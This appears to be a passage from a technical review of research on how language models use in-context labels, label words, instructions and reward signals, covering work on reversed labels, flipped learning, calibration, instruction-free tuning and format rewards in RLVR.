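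A score of 47.4% means that the model followed the reversed labels on slightly more than half of the reviews it answered, so it followed neither the new rule nor the old one reliably. The paper's main measure, the "semantic override rate", counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. No answer can match both, so the rate was zero for every model and would be zero even for a model that followed the examples perfectly. The prompts also began with an instruction to classify each review as positive or negative, which the examples contradicted.

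Examples with wrong labels could still help when the task was otherwise unclear. On pairs of questions from Quora, the same Llama model scored 40.6% without examples, 71.6% with reversed labels and 78.4% with correct ones. Most of the gain did not depend on correct labels. Min and colleagues had found the same with older models.

Eight examples may also be too few. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed many more examples to adopt reversed sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models tested, including some with just over a billion parameters, improved on certain reversed-label tasks as the number of examples grew. A model can improve on such a test by guessing instead of giving its usual answers, so this result does not show that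 the smallest models mastered the reversal.

The effect of changing the labels also depends on the setting. *Seeing the Unseen* compares normal, reversed and abstract labels for the same detection task. In one setting, reversed and abstract labels eventually did as well as normal ones. In another, abstract labels were clearly worse at every number of examples.

Task recognition and task learning may interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities during pretraining and found that they competed. Models in which the two competed more strongly did worse overall when given demonstrations.

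### Label tokens inside the network

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers can block or replace these transfers and see how the answer changes, which gives more direct evidence about what a model takes from its demonstrations.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, found that much of the information in worked examples passes through the label words in GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J. When they stopped the label words from receiving information from the preceding text in the first five layers, the models' answers changed substantially. Doing the same in the last five layers, or to other words chosen at random, had little effect. In the later layers, the label word that received the most attention tended to become the answer.

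The researchers infer that the model first gathers information about each demonstration at its label word, then uses that information to make its prediction. Results were similar with unrelated labels, which suggests that this process depends more on a label's position than on its meaning. Performance fell only slightly when they discarded most of the processed demonstrations and kept little more than the label words.

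Two groups have since tried to separate the parts of this process. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate attention heads behind task recognition and task learning, mainly in Llama 3 8B. They defined task recognition more narrowly than Pan and colleagues, as knowing which words can be answers. The heads they linked to task recognition attended more to the labels in the demonstrations, while those linked to task learning attended mainly to the test item.

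Removing the top 3% of the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of the learning heads left most answers valid but lowered accuracy by about 30 points. Recognition and learning therefore depend at least partly on different heads.

Yang and colleagues also took the output of the recognition heads from prompts with demonstrations and added it to prompts without any, which raised zero-shot accuracy to about the level reached with demonstrations. They conclude that the models did poorly without demonstrations mainly because they had not identified the possible answers. But this cannot explain T0's zero-shot scores, because Yang and colleagues let a model answer with any word, while the rank classification used for T0 considers only the possible answers.

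Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how models learn meaningless labels. A typical prompt paired unpleasant scenes, such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude", with "bar" and pleasant scenes with "foo". They studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned.

An attention head selects earlier tokens by their "keys" and copies the information in their "values". At each label token, the value identified the label and the key recorded what kind of sentence came before it. When the model reached the test sentence, about 90 heads matched that sentence's kind against the stored keys and copied the corresponding label.

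Gao and Gao tested this by transplanting keys and values between almost identical prompts. They first swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, which reverses the right answer. In Qwen3-4B, transplanting only the values at the label tokens in nine of the later layers produced 86% of the swap's effect. When they instead replaced one demonstration's sentence with one of the opposite kind, most of the effect passed through the keys. Substituting a different sentence of the same kind changed almost nothing, so only the sentence's category affected the answer.

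This mechanism uses the pairing, and it exists in models far smaller than those that first followed reversed labels. When the labels were words with a relevant meaning, the same heads accounted for the demonstrations' influence on the answer, while other parts of the network accounted for the influence of the words' meaning. A model's response to reversed labels would then depend on which influence was stronger. The heads also kept their role after instruction tuning. If this also holds for Flan-PaLM, it probably failed to follow reversed labels because the words' meaning had a stronger influence, not because it could not detect the pattern.

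The set of labels in the demonstrations can also override what a model knows about the test item. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six base models with up to 8 billion parameters eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when both labels appeared equally often. A single "dog" label among the eight raised the figure for Qwen3-8B from 0% to 42%. Random labels are less harmful because every possible answer normally still appears in the prompt.

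When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the models gave those words 42% to 67% of the total probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that models treat the labels they have seen as the only permitted answers. In these prompts that is reasonable, since nothing suggests that "dog" is allowed, and eight "cat" labels in a row are fair evidence that the answer is always "cat".

Liu measured which label Llama-3.2-1B favoured at each layer. In the middle layers it favoured the correct label, "dog", almost 100% of the time, even when every demonstration was labelled "cat". By the later layers this had fallen to zero, as the label from the examples replaced the correct one.

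Instruction-tuned models showed the same weakness with plain-text prompts, where their accuracy was 52 to 87 points lower than with balanced labels. Using the chat format from training reduced the gap to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but the benefit varied between model families.

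## Replacing "yes" and "no" with synonyms

T0 answered many tasks with "yes" or "no" during meta-training, and nearly all its RTE templates then required the same two words, so its accuracy on RTE may depend on them. *Guess the Instruction!* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "label overfitting" for when a model comes to favor the labels in its training data and does worse on tasks that need others. If T0 has this problem, replacing "yes" and "no" with synonyms should lower its scores, even on tasks from its training.

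Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned models on labelled examples and saw them learn more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" as the answers. Ye and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind RoSPr, replaced "yes" and "no" with synonyms and gave the models no examples. They also developed Flipped Learning, a form of meta-training in which the model never has to produce a label.

### Predicting the instruction from the answer

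Standard scoring gives the model the instruction and the input and picks the most probable label. The flipped model gets the input and one candidate label, and predicts the instruction. For the Iraq item, the evaluator would show it the two headlines followed by "yes", with a gap in place of "Can we infer that", and then do the same with "no". The answer is the label that makes the missing words more probable.

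Bayes' rule connects the two methods:

$$P(l \mid I, x) = \frac{P(I \mid x, l)\, P(l \mid x)}{P(I \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every label, so it cannot affect the ranking. The term $P(l \mid x)$ is the label's probability after the input alone, with no instruction. Ye and colleagues assume that this is equal for all labels and drop it:

$$\arg\max_{l} P(l \mid I, x) = \arg\max_{l} P(I \mid x, l)\, P(l \mid x) \approx \arg\max_{l} P(I \mid x, l)$$

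The assumption is often false, since some words are more common than others. But dropping the term can correct an error that standard scoring produces. The table uses invented probabilities for the Iraq item, whose correct answer is negative.

| Label | Probability after the input alone | Probability after input and instruction | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.200 | 0.240 | × 1.2 |
| no | 0.200 | 0.360 | × 1.8 |
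| correct | 0.030 | 0.036 | × 1.2 |
| incorrect | 0.010 | 0.018 | × 1.8 |

The instruction favours the negative answer equally strongly in both pairs. Standard scoring picks the right answer from "yes" and "no", but the wrong one from "correct" and "incorrect", because "correct" started out three times as probable as "incorrect". By Bayes' rule, $P(I \mid x, l)$ is proportional to the increase in the last column, so flipped scoring gets the item right with either pair.

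Dropping the term can also do harm. A glowing film review makes "positive" more likely than "negative" even without an instruction. Suppose the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" are 0.06 and 0.01 after the review alone, and 0.60 and 0.15 with the instruction added. The probability of "positive" rises tenfold and that of "negative" fifteenfold, so flipped scoring would label the review negative.

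Training the model to predict instructions brought a problem of its own. Every item under a template has the same instruction, and two short texts followed by "yes" or "no" may be enough to give it away. Ye and colleagues found that their model produced the instruction whether or not the label was right, which they put down to shortcut learning. They therefore added an unlikelihood loss, which penalises the model for predicting the instruction after a wrong label. With $l_c$ as the correct label, $l_w$ as a randomly chosen wrong one and $I_t$ as the instruction's *t*th token, the full loss is

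$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(I_t \mid x, l_c, I_{<t}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{t} \log\big(1 - P(I_t \mid x, l_w, I_{<t})\big)$$

with λ set to 3. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.9 after a wrong label, the penalty for that token, before weighting, is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.1 it is only 0.11. Without the unlikelihood loss, performance dropped sharply. Adding the same kind of loss to a standard model made it worse at classification and barely better at multiple choice, so the loss alone does not explain the flipped model's results.

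This training also weakens the link with Bayes' rule, because it lowers the instruction's probability after wrong labels, no matter how naturally the instruction would follow them. The model's score is therefore closer to a learned judgement of whether the label fits than to an estimate of how likely the instruction is.

### Twenty sets of labels

Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 in this way on 20 of T0's datasets, using about 5% of the computing power used to train the T0 of the same size. For comparison, they trained a "direct" model on the same datasets with the standard objective.

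They then tested the models with 20 sets of label words, including the usual "yes" and "no" as well as "true" and "false", "agree" and "disagree", and "yep" and "nope". For CB, which has three labels, they added a third word to each set, such as "maybe" or "could be". The training data had included two of the five datasets, IMDB (film reviews) and PAWS (paraphrase pairs). The table shows the flipped model's lead in macro-F1 points, averaged over the label sets.

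| Dataset | In the training data | Lead over T0 (3B) | Lead over direct model (3B) | Lead over T0 (11B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | no | 23.4 | 16.4 | 19.7 |
| CB | no | 18.8 | 13.5 | 12.3 |
| WSC or WiC | no | 10.9 | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| IMDB | yes | 25.6 | 20.7 | 26.6 |
| PAWS | yes | 46.7 | 34.7 | 31.9 |

The identity of the third dataset is unclear even in the final version of the paper, which names WSC alongside the results but WiC in the experiment description and the list of labels.

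The direct model is the fairest comparison for the flipped model, because T0 differs from the flipped model in several ways besides its objective. On RTE, the direct model scored seven points higher than the T0 of the same size, although both had the same objective. The comparison between the direct and flipped models is still imperfect, because they started from different versions of T5, each chosen to suit its objective.

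The gaps also look larger in macro-F1 than they would in accuracy. A model that answers every RTE item with the positive label has an accuracy of 52.7% but a macro-F1 of 34.5%, because its F1 on the negative label is zero. If an unfamiliar pair of answer words leads T0 to give the same answer every time, its macro-F1 will fall much more than its accuracy.

The standard models still had the highest scores when used with their best label pairs, which were mostly familiar ones such as "yes" and "no". With RTE's ordinary templates, the 11-billion-parameter T0 had a macro-F1 of 80.9%, compared with 72.8% for the direct model and 71.0% for the flipped model. But the flipped model's score fell less when the label words changed.

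Some of the label sets are poor synonyms. "Always" and "never" are stronger than "yes" and "no", and a hypothesis that does not follow from its premise need not be "impossible". The list also includes "willing" and "unwilling", "without doubt" and "refused", and, for CB, "yea", "nah" and "nn". A person would struggle to answer an entailment question with some of these. The averages therefore combine failures on real synonyms with reasonable difficulty using odd words, and the paper does not report how much each pair contributed.

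Still, the flipped model did better with the same unusual words. It receives the label as input instead of generating it, so the word's own probability matters less, but it must still connect "nope" with a negative answer to score well. A 3-billion-parameter T5 can evidently learn many such connections. T0 therefore probably did worse at least partly because it had to generate unfamiliar words, so its lower scores are weak evidence that it had not learned what they meant.

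### Whether T0's tests were too easy

Ye and colleagues conclude that the original evaluation of T0 overestimated how well it generalises, because most of the new classification tasks reused labels from training. They argue that a truly new task might not have "yes" and "no" as its labels.

The results on IMDB and PAWS best support this claim. T0 had trained on both datasets, yet the flipped model outperformed the larger T0 by more on them than on the three new datasets. Training on a task evidently did not protect T0 against a change in the answer words.

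But the same results could also mean that T0 can classify film reviews and fails only when it has to answer with strange words. In that case, its low score with those words underestimates its grasp of sentiment. Likewise, its RTE score with "yes" and "no" may fairly measure its ability to judge entailment, but that score overestimates its ability to handle a task with its own vocabulary, which users need when they write their own labels.

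Reused labels also cannot explain all of T0's success on new tasks, because the answers in COPA and StoryCloze are whole sentences that differ from item to item. The larger T0 scored 91.5% on COPA and 92.4% on StoryCloze. The direct and flipped models scored almost the same on COPA, at 89.6% and 89.9%.

The flipped model had a modest advantage on tasks with new answers in general. Ye and colleagues point to CB and ANLI, where "maybe" was a new label and the standard models favoured "yes" and "no". The flipped model beat the direct one by two to five points on these datasets. Over 14 BIG-bench tasks, most of them with unfamiliar labels, it averaged 48.57%, compared with 43.75% for the direct model and 46.79% for the larger T0. Two tasks, one on Hindu mythology and one on recognising unanswerable questions, account for all of its lead over T0. On the other twelve, T0 was half a point ahead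 on average. T0 also led by 57.5% to 55.7% across 14 more conventional datasets.

### Competing words and calibration

The worked example above depends on one word being more common than another. Synonyms outside the list of choices can also take probability from the right answer, as described in the first section. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In their example, a model asked what to submerge oneself in may choose "puddle" over "whirlpool bath" because most of the probability went to "bathtub", which was not one of the choices. GPT-3 also ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

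Their remedy is a variant of the unconditional normalisation from the first section. It divides by the answer's probability after a short phrase typical of the task, instead of after a bare "Answer:". For "The bar closed because", the phrase is "because". With the largest GPT-3, this method raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 56.0% to 64.3% on RTE. It lowered accuracy on the easier half of ARC, another science set, from 73.5% to 63.3%.

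Contextual calibration, the method in *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label when a dummy such as "N/A" replaces the test input and the rest of the prompt stays the same. An unbiased model should find all labels equally likely for the dummy. In one sentiment prompt with two worked examples, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% for "N/A", leaving 38.2% for "Negative". Suppose it then gives a real review 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". Dividing gives 0.60/0.618 ≈ 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 ≈ 1.05 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative".

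All these corrections, including flipped scoring, compare a label's probability with a baseline:

| Method | Baseline: the label's probability after |
|---|---|
| Holtzman and colleagues | a short phrase typical of the task |
| Contextual calibration | the instruction with a dummy input |
| Flipped scoring, by Bayes' rule | the real input without the instruction |

When Ye and colleagues calibrated the smaller T0 with an empty string as the dummy input, its average score fell from 36.8% to 33.6% on classification and from 55.5% to 46.4% on multiple choice, even though calibration might be expected to give T0 much of the flipped model's benefit. They do not explain the drop, but other studies suggest several possible reasons.

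The correction may have been largely unnecessary. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed that competition from other words cannot change the answer if the probability left for them is smaller than the gap between the top two choices. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left for every other string. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", adding it would bring "puddle" only to 0.45, and the answer would stay the same.

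They applied this test to six models on three multiple-choice datasets. When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' answers. Listing the options accounted for most of their share of the probability. On one exam, it raised that share from about zero to 67% on average, and adding the question contributed only three more points. For the two strongest models, one of them the instruction-tuned Flan-T5, dividing each option's probability by a baseline usually lowered accuracy. It improved accuracy for models without instruction tuning when the prompt did not list the options.

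The dummy input may also be a bad baseline for tasks with two texts. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that when both texts are "N/A", a model's answer can lean towards entailment because the texts are identical. That lean is justified, but calibration wrongly corrects for it as a bias. Two empty strings are also identical, so the same thing may have happened to T0 on RTE.

Long answers are another likely cause, particularly for the larger loss on multiple choice. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) applied contextual calibration, which divides a label's probability by its probability after a dummy input, to labels of several tokens. For these labels, the divisor can be so small that the label ranks above all shorter ones whatever the real input. Calibration lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 over eight datasets from 54.2%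 to 15.4%. With a correction for length before calibration, F1 was 63.5%. These figures come from prompts with five worked examples, but the corrected method was also ahead on most datasets without any.

The averages in the calibration test match T0's scores in the main benchmark, so Ye and colleagues seem to have calibrated T0 only with the usual label words. They do not report calibrated results for the 20 label sets, where unequal base probabilities should do the most damage. Their test is good evidence that calibration did not help T0 on ordinary benchmarks, but it does not show whether calibration would have helped with synonyms.

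T0's behaviour elsewhere suggests that it might have. The smaller T0 scored 8.93% on CB with "guaranteed", "possible" and "impossible" (see the section on soft prompts). It probably answered "possible" every time, since 8.93% is five items out of 56, exactly the score for always giving CB's rarest label. Holtzman and colleagues got the same 8.9% from GPT-3 when they ignored the question and picked the label with the highest baseline probability.

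### Label words in later models

Instruction-tuned models released since then still depend on the choice of label words. *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification* (Li, Zhao and Scarton, 2024; appeared at EMNLP 2025) studied stance classification, where a model judges whether a text supports or opposes a claim. The researchers gathered the various label names used in existing datasets, added words from a thesaurus-like database and from Claude, and removed unsuitable ones by hand.

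Each prompt listed the permitted labels, and the prompts differed only in the label words. The models nearly always replied with one of the listed words, so the results do not depend on comparing probabilities. The table gives macro-F1 for Llama 3.1 8B on the four two-label datasets.

| Dataset | Its own labels | Score with its own labels | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspectrum | support, undermine | 80.9% | 37.6% | 83.2% | 90.9% |
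| IBMCS | pro, con | 75.9% | 30.0% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Snopes | agree, refute | 66.0% | 43.5% | 66.8% | 74.8% |
| SCD | for, against | 74.9% | 62.9% | 73.7% | 76.9% |

Average scores with synonyms are close to or above the scores with the original labels, so most synonyms did not lower performance. A few sets did, and some of these made a model repeat one answer. For example, Flan-T5 almost always chose "support" on one dataset when the options were "support", "deny" and "neither". Longer labels such as "agree with the claim" made little difference on average, though in one case performance dropped by more than 20 points.

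Competition from unlisted words does not explain these results. Li and colleagues also prompted the models with the original labels and counted the probability of each answer's synonyms towards that answer. This hardly changed the scores, because the models already assigned most of the probability to the listed words.

The fit between the words and the question doesn't seem to be the main cause either. The researchers' method, LOADS, picks label words without needing any right answers. It measures the activity of units in the model's last layer as the model begins its answer, and selects words that produce fewer extreme values, because having fewer of them tended to go with higher scores. For Llama 3 it chose "endorse" and "deny" on every stance dataset, but for other models it often chose different words. If some words suited the question better, the same ones should have suited most models.

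Using 100 unlabelled texts, LOADS raised Llama 3.1's score on IBMCS from 67.8% to 88.6% on new test items. But on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the labels it chose lowered Flan-T5's score from 92.1% to 85.6% in the 3-billion-parameter version and from 91.8% to 77.4% in a larger one. The two Llama models did about equally well with either set of labels. Flan-T5 had trained on AG News with the original labels, and Li and colleagues attribute those labels' advantage to this overlap. The result is consistent with label overfitting.

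Yes/no questions also elicit biased answers from larger models. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Braun rephrased classification questions about legal texts in the style of a survey and put them to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. When asked "do you agree" with "yes" and "no" as the options, the models answered "no" more often than they did with a neutral wording, whereas people usually tend to agree. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports extreme preferences for either "yes" or "no" in models from 2026, including some that reason before answering, and suggests that calibration could often remove these preferences.

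*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tried to separate a model's verdict from the word that expresses it, using twenty moral dilemmas and ten frontier models. Bias from the form of the answer was widespread but varied by model, and it accounted for almost all of the largest apparent biases. Inconsistent yes/no answers are therefore poor evidence that a model has no settled view.

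Label wording can matter less when a model works out the answer before choosing a label. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025), changing "True or False" to "Yes or No" on school arithmetic problems lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 15 and 27 points under two types of prompt. With a prompt to solve the problem first, the loss was only about a third of a point. GPT-3.5 was already an old model by 2025, but the result fits the idea that unfamiliar labels interfere more with stating an answer than with finding it.

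Another remedy is to vary the label words during training. In *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder*, Beskorovainyi (2026) compared two versions of a small Russian-language classifier. The later version was trained with many of its labels in several wordings. Both sorted the same 1,000 requests by topic, choosing from five labels for each request, so guessing would score 20%.

| Label wording | Earlier version | Version trained on more wordings |
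|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Russian words, in both versions' training | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Jargon borrowed from English | 63.3% | 85.5% |
| Office slang | 64.8% | 78.0% |
| Codes with no stated meaning | 26.5% | 27.0% |

The earlier version lost more than 30 points when slang replaced familiar labels, although the requests were identical. Training on more wordings recovered nearly half of that loss, but it did not help with codes, which have no meaning. The jargon result is not fully independent of the training, because Beskorovainyi added similar borrowed forms to the training labels after an earlier attempt failed to raise that score. A separate AI session produced the slang labels without access to their scores. The two versions also differed in training length and some other details, so the extra wordings may not account for the whole gain.

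## Instruction tuning with the task description removed

Most of the experiments so far changed the prompt after instruction tuning. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, instead changed the training instructions, deleting everything from the task descriptions except the permitted answers. The resulting models did about as well on new tasks as models trained with the full descriptions. They concluded that much of the benefit of instruction tuning may come from superficial patterns such as the form of the answers.

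### Full and simplified definitions

Kung and Peng fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on 756 tasks from the Super-NaturalInstructions collection and tested it on 119 others. Each task in the collection has a written definition, some correct worked examples and some deliberately wrong ones.

The table shows the two kinds of change they made and paraphrases the original definition of a task about short stories. The grammar examples come from *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prints one of the collection's tasks in full.

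| Part of the prompt | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Read a story with two possible middles. Choose the middle that makes the story implausible, and answer 1 or 2. | Label: 1. Label: 2. |
| Worked example for correcting grammar | "The car's wheel are loose." becomes "The car's wheel is loose." | "This way is the way to go." becomes "This way may be the way to go." |

Free-writing tasks have no list of permitted answers, so their simplified definitions were empty. Kung and Peng call the altered worked examples "delusive" because their answers have the right format but are wrong. The answer in the table's example is a complete English sentence, as the task requires, but it corrects nothing. The model still trained on the right answer to the item that followed, since only the worked example in the prompt was wrong.

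Models trained and tested with simplified definitions scored almost the same as models given the originals, whether they had 10 or 800 training items per task. This held for exact match (the share of outputs identical to the reference answer) in classification and for ROUGE-L (a measure of overlapping wording) in writing tasks. Training on delusive examples also did almost no harm with up to 50 items per task, though correct examples had a slight advantage at 200. Kung and Peng then retrained the 3-billion-parameter T0 on its own data with simplified prompts. It scored 60.69 overall, compared with 61.93 for the full prompts.

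Full definitions did have a small advantage when the researchers scored classification answers by how much their wording overlapped with the correct answer. They traced part of this advantage to a task about what a number in a text refers to. The correct answer began with the word "REFERENCE" in 94% of the test items, and the definition mentioned that word eight times. The model trained on full definitions used the word in 55% of its answers and the other model in 4%, but neither model got the rest of any of these answers right.

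In the tests of definitions, every prompt also had two correct worked examples, which can reveal the task by themselves. For example, two stories with the implausible middle marked might be enough to show what "1" and "2" mean. The definition may therefore have been redundant, which weakens the experiment's main conclusion. The result does not show that a model given only a definition would ignore its meaning.

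### Guessing among the permitted answers

To see where the gains came from, Kung and Peng compared their models with a program that picks a permitted answer at random, which scored 42.6% on the classification tasks. T5 scored 12.78% before instruction tuning and 43% after training on one item per task, about the same as random guessing. With that training, the share of its answers that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%.

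These figures allow a calculation that Kung and Peng do not make. Let *q* be the share of answers that are valid labels and *u* the share of valid answers that are right. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = q \times u$$

and dividing accuracy by *q* shows how well a model chooses when it gives a valid answer at all.

| Model | Valid answers | Exact match | Exact match divided by valid share |
|---|---|---|---|
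| T5 before instruction tuning | 27% | 12.78% | about 47% |
| T5 after one item per task | 97% | 43% | about 44% |
| T5 after 10 items per task | 96.23% | 44.29% | about 46% |
| T0 | 64.61% | 34.03% | about 53% |
| Random guessing | 100% | 42.6% | 42.6% |

By this estimate, the early gain comes entirely from learning the answer format. When the untuned model gave a valid answer, it chose about as well as the tuned one, but it seldom gave a valid answer. With 200 items per task, exact match reached 52%. At least 52% of the model's valid answers were therefore correct, so the later gain does reflect better choices.

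The division is only approximate because the figures are averages over many tasks. Suppose a model gives valid answers to 10% of the items in one task, all of them right, and to 90% of the items in another, all of them wrong. Its average accuracy is 5% and its average valid share is 50%, so the division gives 10%, although the average of the two tasks' separate rates (100% and 0%) is 50%. Chang, Zhang and Wu use the same identity in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) and stress that it describes a score but does not explain its cause. A model may also give valid answers mainly to the items that are easy for it.

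Kung and Peng also tested T0 with constrained decoding, which lets a model produce only words that lead to a permitted label. Its accuracy rose from 34.03% to 51.31%, close to the 53% from the division, while the T5 model with 10 items per task rose only from 44.29% to 47.12%. T0 was the most accurate of the three models under this restriction, though it had scored below random guessing without it.

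The random baseline has limited bearing on T0's original results because those came from rank classification, which ranks only the permitted labels. T0's gain on RTE therefore cannot come from learning which answers are allowed. The format gain that Kung and Peng found applies to tests in which a model writes its answer freely.

### Where definitions and examples did matter

Kung and Peng found that definitions mattered more for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on about 52,000 varied instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. On writing tasks, removing the definition lowered its ROUGE-L score from 44.40 to 34.80. On classification tasks, replacing the definition with a list of labels lowered exact match only from 45.08% to 41.66%. Alpaca had always been trained with instructions, so the unfamiliar prompt may explain part of the drop. When the researchers trained Alpaca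 further on Super-NaturalInstructions, the version given simplified definitions scored only about three points lower than the version given full definitions on both kinds of task.

Wrong worked examples also lowered scores when they appeared at test time, even for models that had trained on wrong examples. This seems to conflict with the finding that random labels in a prompt do little harm, but the worst losses were in analogy tasks rather than ordinary classification. In an analogy task such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle", a wrong example can hide the relation the model is supposed to apply.

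In a more severe test of definitions, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters on the same collection, then gave them definitions from other tasks.

| Test tasks | Right definition, no examples | Wrong definition, no examples | Right definition, two examples | Wrong definition, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | 40.1% | 1.2% | 46.6% | 28.3% |
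| Whether a question is answerable | 49.8% | 2.4% | 63.6% | 53.3% |

The models clearly used the definitions. But scores of 1% or 2% are far below guessing, so most of the answers cannot have been valid labels. The models probably gave the kind of answer that the wrong definition described, as one would also expect if they used definitions mainly to find the permitted answers. They seem to have needed more than the label words, because entailment accuracy without examples fell to 8.6% when the words of the right definition were all present but shuffled.

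The last column supports the objection about worked examples. On the answerability tasks, models did better with two examples and a wrong definition than with the right definition alone. Examples could similarly have made up for the missing definitions in Kung and Peng's main test.

Kung and Peng did not test any model above 7 billion parameters or any training with human feedback. They also point out that a pretrained model may already understand instructions to some degree, which they did not examine.

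### Training on answers alone

If that is so, instruction tuning need not teach a model what instructions mean, and deleting them from training should do limited damage. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tried this with open-ended requests, such as asking for a recipe. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,030 good responses with the instructions deleted, a method they call response tuning, then tested it on ordinary instructions.

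Another language model compared the answers of a Llama-2-7B tuned only on responses with those of a Llama-2-7B tuned on the instructions too. The response-tuned model won 43.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality, while the untuned model won 2.4%. Results were similar for OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining. Training responses that repeat the request could have revealed the instructions, but removing most of this repetition hardly changed the result. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of training to study how well models can process instructions after pretraining alone.

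Hewitt and colleagues also checked whether a model gives a higher probability to the right response to an instruction than to a good response to some other instruction. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after instruction tuning. The untuned model could already match instructions with responses, but it gave all good responses too little probability to generate them.

Training on a narrow task could also bring out this ability. A Llama-2-7B trained only on school arithmetic problems won 23.7% of its comparisons with the instruction-tuned model, and one trained only on poems won 22.9%. Both mostly answered other requests normally, though the arithmetic model tended to end its answers with four hash signs and a number, as in its training data. But a model trained on chess games answered almost everything with chess moves.

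In the most extreme test, the researchers applied three handwritten rules to the model's probabilities instead of training it. The rules made the response more likely to end as it grew longer, discouraged repeated words, and changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of the comparisons, ten times its usual rate.

These results change how to interpret Kung and Peng's findings. Training that teaches only the form of an answer can produce a model that responds to the meaning of instructions, if the model already learned to do so in pretraining. A gain from learning the answer format therefore shows only that the training did not have to teach the model to understand its task, which is weak evidence that the model lacks that understanding.

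### Rewards for format

The same question arose in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce solutions like the rewarded ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correctness check with rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer.

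Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Training it with rewards for correct answers added 29.1 points. Rewarding any solution that contained a boxed expression, the usual way to mark a final answer in mathematical typesetting, added 13.8 points. Random rewards added 21.4 points, and rewarding selected wrong answers added 24.1.

A reward for format can evidently change how a model works on a problem as well as where it puts the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, although it cannot run the code. Before training, it was right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it did not. Rewarding boxed answers raised the share of solutions with code from 65% to around 90%. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxes only in solutions without Python, the gain in accuracy disappeared, so clearer answers alone do not explain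 it.

Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with the uninformative rewards, but a later comparison found that format had a broader effect. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewarded solutions whose answers had a valid mathematical form, whether or not the answers were correct. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems. The last column divides the gain from the format reward by the gain from the correctness reward.

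| Starting model | Before | Correctness reward | Format reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with further training | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 44% |

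For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the two rewards had nearly the same effect for about the first 15 training steps, which produced about 85% of the total improvement. After that, the model with the format reward barely improved. DeepSeek-Math-7B's starting score was so close to zero that its main problem was probably giving an answer the scoring program could read. The shares were lower for Llama and Mathstral, so more of their improvement may have come from something that only correct rewards could teach.

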